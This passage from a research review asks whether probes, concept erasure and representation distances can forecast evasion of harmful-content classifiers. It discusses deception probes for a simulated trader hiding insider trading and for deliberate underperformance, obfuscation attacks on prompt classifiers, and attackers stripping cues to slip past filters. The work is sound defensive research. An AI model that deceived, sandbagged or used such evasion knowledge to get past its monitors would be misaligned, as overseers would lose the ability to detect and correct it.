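If the directions don't overlap and *T* and *N* agree in 90% of the training data, CF_N is 0.8. Klein's simulated probes, which first rescale each coordinate, reached about 0.75. If *T* and *N* are uncorrelated in the training data, ρ is 0.5 and CF_N equals *c*. Balancing the data therefore removes only the sensitivity that comes from the correlation. In the simulations with balanced data, increasing the overlap raised the sensitivity of ordinary probes by 0.83 to 0.87 but changed their AUC by at most 0.03.

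AUC barely changes because the nuisance helps about as many comparisons as it hurts. With balanced training data, the score is T + cN plus noise. Suppose the noise in the score has standard deviation 1. Without overlap, AUC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. If *c* is 0.8, half of the comparisons between an input with the target and one without it involve the same value of *N*, which cancels. In a quarter of them, *N* widens the gap from 1 to 1.8, and in the remaining quarter it narrows the gap to 0.2. AUC becomes

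½Φ(1/√2) + ¼Φ(1.8/√2) + ¼Φ(0.2/√2) ≈ 0.74.

CF_N has gone from 0 to 0.8, while AUC has dropped by 0.02. But an attacker who removes the cue from every harmful text gets only the unfavourable comparisons, not a random sample of them.

A probe's weights could partly cancel the nuisance, but this helps only when there is little noise. With noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, the best linear weights for this example still have a CF_N of 0.73. With standard deviation 0.1, CF_N falls to 0.08. Similarly, Klein found that logistic regression inherited the overlap in the noisy simulation but much less of it in the restaurant reviews, where the target is easier to decode.

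Klein also tried to remove the cue before training. The method computes how the nuisance shifts the vectors within each target class, projects those shifts out and fits a logistic regression to what remains. The table shows CF_N with and without this step for probes trained on correlated data.

| Target and nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.83 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.14 |
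| Occupation, gender | 0.22 → 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Negative review, first person | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.10 → 0.04 |
| Toxicity, group mentioned | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.18 |

Erasure lowered the sensitivity but usually didn't remove it. AUC fell by less than 0.01 except for toxicity, where it fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Some of the remaining sensitivity may be estimation error, because only a tenth of the training examples broke the correlation.

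Klein did manage to choose better probes without any edited texts by using one measure, the AUC on only those examples in which the target and the nuisance disagree. For a content classifier, these would be harmful texts without the cue and harmless texts with it. Selecting ordinary probes by this measure on development data, instead of by overall AUC, lowered the average CF_N from 0.69 to 0.54 for service on Qwen and from 0.22 to 0.13 for occupation. When erased probes were also among the candidates, the figures were 0.34 and 0.03. This is evidence that ordinary data can be used to predict sensitivity to an edit, provided that a developer has thought of the cue, labelled it and collected enough exceptions. Klein used the measure to rank probes for a given cue and didn't test whether it can rank cues for a given probe.

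### Probe weights and distances between vectors

A developer might instead assume that the directions with the largest probe weights will matter most on new data. Yoo and Skapars tested this assumption in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), using probes for deceptive answers by Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. In two, a simulated trader hides insider trading, either in a report or when questioned, and in the third, a model deliberately underperforms.

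They described each vector by its 100 *principal components*, the directions in which the training vectors vary most. They then used labels from the new data to search for the components on which a probe trained only on role-playing transferred best. This took 8 to 15 components on average.

| AUC on new data | Insider trading, report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
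| Components found using labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

(The full-representation probe already reached 0.874 when the trader was questioned, which left little room for improvement.)

Weight size didn't identify the useful components. Of the 15 components with the largest weights in the original probe, the search picked at most one for any of the new datasets. Probes restricted to the high-weight components transferred no better than the full probe. Ranking components by how much the vectors vary along them also failed on the two harder datasets. Even choosing components by their weights in a probe trained on the new data worked poorly, and for deliberate underperformance, transfer fell below chance.

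Selecting components by interpreting them worked better. Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the training examples at both ends of each component, asked it to describe the contrast, and had it rate how likely the contrast was to reveal deception in other settings. On the report dataset, the 19 components with the top rating closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the search. On deliberate underperformance, they closed 25%. This selection used no labels from the new data. The evidence comes from one language model and one training dataset of 231 usable answers, so the method is promising but not yet established. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues about probes that mix in correlated features may partly explain why the weights failed.

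Other researchers have proposed distances between vectors as a warning sign. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, trained three BERT-type classifiers to sort prompts into four classes of equal size: clean prompts, prompts with an instruction added at the start, prompts with an instruction added at the end, and prompts obfuscated with look-alike letters, invisible characters and emoji. All three were about 99% accurate. In DistilBERT, the only model for which they report distances, the average distance between a clean and an obfuscated prompt was 24.34, but the shortest was 1.02, less than the average distance of 1.71 between two clean prompts. They conclude that the representation is fragile despite the high accuracy.

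The overlap may simply consist largely of errors that the accuracy figure already counts. The average and spread of the reported distances are roughly what one would expect if 3% to 4% of the obfuscated prompts lay among the clean ones and the rest lay as far away as the other classes. The overlapping prompts would make up just under 1% of the data, close to the 0.7% of prompts that the classifier got wrong. Some of the obfuscated prompts may also have changed very little, because the procedure applied its alterations at random.

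A minimum distance is a weak warning sign. It depends on a single pair of vectors and tends to shrink as the sample grows. It also ignores direction, so two close vectors can still be on opposite sides of the boundary. Most importantly, the obfuscated prompts came from the same process as the training data, so they don't include a new kind of obfuscation that defeats the classifier, which is the failure the distance would need to predict.

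### Numbers from erasure

Two of the numbers that erasure yields can't rank concepts or correlate with a classifier's failures, because they don't vary. LEACE removes one direction for any two-class concept that is linearly readable. As He and colleagues point out, a new linear probe trained on the data used to fit LEACE has an AUC of 0.5 for every concept. The number of INLP rounds does vary, but it has no known link to what a classifier misses.

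The change in a frozen classifier's score after erasure varies between cues, but it reflects the covariance between the score and the cue. As the earlier examples showed, it can therefore predict misses for a cue that the classifier ignores and no misses for a disguise that causes them. In the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, LEACE ranked the effects of edits to individual texts no better than chance.

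Statistics computed before an erasure can forecast one thing well: how much the erasure will harm a linear classifier. He and colleagues derived a formula that predicts this harm from the classifier's AUC within each group and the strength of the correlation between task and concept. The calculation is the same kind as in the earlier example with commands and questions.

Across 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, the formula's predictions explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the loss on comparisons between groups. A baseline that used only the strength of the correlation explained 41% to 53%. On the chest X-rays, the formula predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128. He and colleagues tested the formula well, because they fixed their hypotheses before the main experiment and compared it with a simple baseline. An engineer could use the formula to decide whether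 erasing a cue from a content classifier is worth the predicted loss. It doesn't cover disguised inputs, and it greatly overestimates the loss for small neural networks.

Two searches of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that measured several concepts by erasure and correlated the results with evasion rates for a harmful-content classifier. An older study, or one published elsewhere, may exist. The nearest match was *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which does not use erasure. It compares language models by how they respond to prompts and predicts how often attacks on each model will succeed. Predictions for one category of attack, made from responses to another, had smaller errors than assigning every model the average success rate and, in most cases, than a baseline that used the model's family.

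### An internal measure that did predict failures

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, provides a model for the missing study, although it concerns image generators. The generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. Developers have tried to erase concepts such as nudity from them by editing their weights or by steering each step away from the concept. Zhu measured how strongly the erased model resists producing the concept by searching for the smallest push that brings it back:

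½ Σ_t ‖u_t‖² Δt,

where u_t is the push at step *t* and Δt is the length of the step. Two image detectors had to agree that the concept had returned. In the ideal version of this calculation, the smallest push equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the concept unaided. The measure therefore has a theoretical link to the failure it is meant to predict, which the number of erased directions lacks.

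To measure the failures separately, Zhu generated 1,500 images from each erased model with ordinary prompts that named the concept and counted how often it reappeared, using other detectors. For nudity, the results were:

| Erasure method | Push needed | Images showing nudity |
|---|---|---|
| RECE (edits weights) | 224.5 | 1.4% |
| ESD (edits weights) | 75.5 | 9.8% |
| UCE (edits weights) | 3.9 | 16.4% |
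| SLD (steers each step) | near 0 | 85.5% |

Across 18 combinations of concept and method, the rank correlation between the push and the leak rate was −0.76 (95% interval −0.92 to −0.69). In all 18 of Zhu's comparisons between two methods for the same concept, the method that needed the larger push leaked less. Zhu also fitted a curve from push to leak rate on all concepts but one and used it to rank the methods by leak rate for the remaining concept. The predicted order was correct in every comparison.

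Eleven of the 18 comparisons were easy because they involved SLD, which doesn't change the weights and did little to stop explicit prompts. The other seven were also correct, but they come from only a few concepts. Zhu claims only that the ranking is reliable, because the numbers depend on how long the search runs. In one outlying case, the push fell from 286 to 152 when the search ran 2.5 times as long.

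The leak rates were also measured on ordinary prompts. Some models that needed a large push were still vulnerable to text attacks, so the measure predicts everyday failures better than it predicts vulnerability to attacks. This limit would matter even more for a content classifier, because its most important failures are deliberate evasions.

### What a test on content classifiers would need

In a comparable study, researchers would choose the cues and fix the measures, including the layer, token position and erasure method, before computing any evasion rates. Otherwise, a measure could appear to predict evasion by chance. With 20 cues, an unrelated measure has a 5% chance of correlating with the evasion rates more strongly than about 0.44 in either direction. If researchers try ten such measures, all independent, the chance that at least one correlates this strongly is 40%.

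The researchers would then edit harmful texts that the classifier catches, changing one cue at a time, and have people check that each edited text is still harmful. As in Klein's experiments, they would need placebo edits, such as replacing neutral words with synonyms, because any edit can push some texts below the threshold. The evasion rate for a cue would be the share of texts missed after the real edit minus the share missed after a placebo edit of similar size. Reporting this rate at both the original threshold and a reset one would distinguish a shift in scores from poorer ranking.

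The forecast should be tested on kinds of alteration that were not used to develop it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods for predicting performance on 29 unfamiliar datasets and reports that most do well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural changes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. Some performed well under small changes in the data but lost their advantage under larger ones. A measure that predicts misses caused by typing errors may therefore be of little use for predicting those caused by paraphrases or role-play.

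The measures would also have to predict evasion better than simple baselines. Obvious candidates are how much more often the cue accompanies harm in the training data, the classifier's recall on harmful texts that already lack the cue, and how far the edit moves the representation, which requires the edited texts but no labels. If recall on harmful texts without the cue predicts evasion as well as any probe or eraser does, developers don't need the more complicated measurement.

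Finally, the study needs many cues, because each cue contributes only one point to the correlation. The usual confidence interval for a correlation *r* over *n* cues comes from the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.5 and n = 20, *z* is 0.549 with a standard error of 0.243. Converting the limits back to correlations gives a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.77, so the forecast could be anywhere from nearly useless to good. With 100 cues, the interval is 0.34 to 0.63.

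Negative results from small samples are just as uncertain. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a study of medical models, examined whether data changes that are easier to detect also harm predictions more. For one detection method, the correlation over 16 cases was 0.258, which the paper calls weak. By the same calculation, its 95% interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.67.

Even 100 cues may provide fewer than 100 independent data points, because related cues such as alarming words, blunt commands and explicit requests for instructions often occur together. The probes that Shah and colleagues trained for 55 harm categories were nearly copies of one another, so a correlation across those categories would have had far fewer than 55 independent data points. Noise in the estimated evasion rates would also weaken the observed correlation. If the true rates vary between cues with a standard deviation of 10 percentage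 points, and each estimate comes from 100 texts with a standard error of 5 points, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.45.
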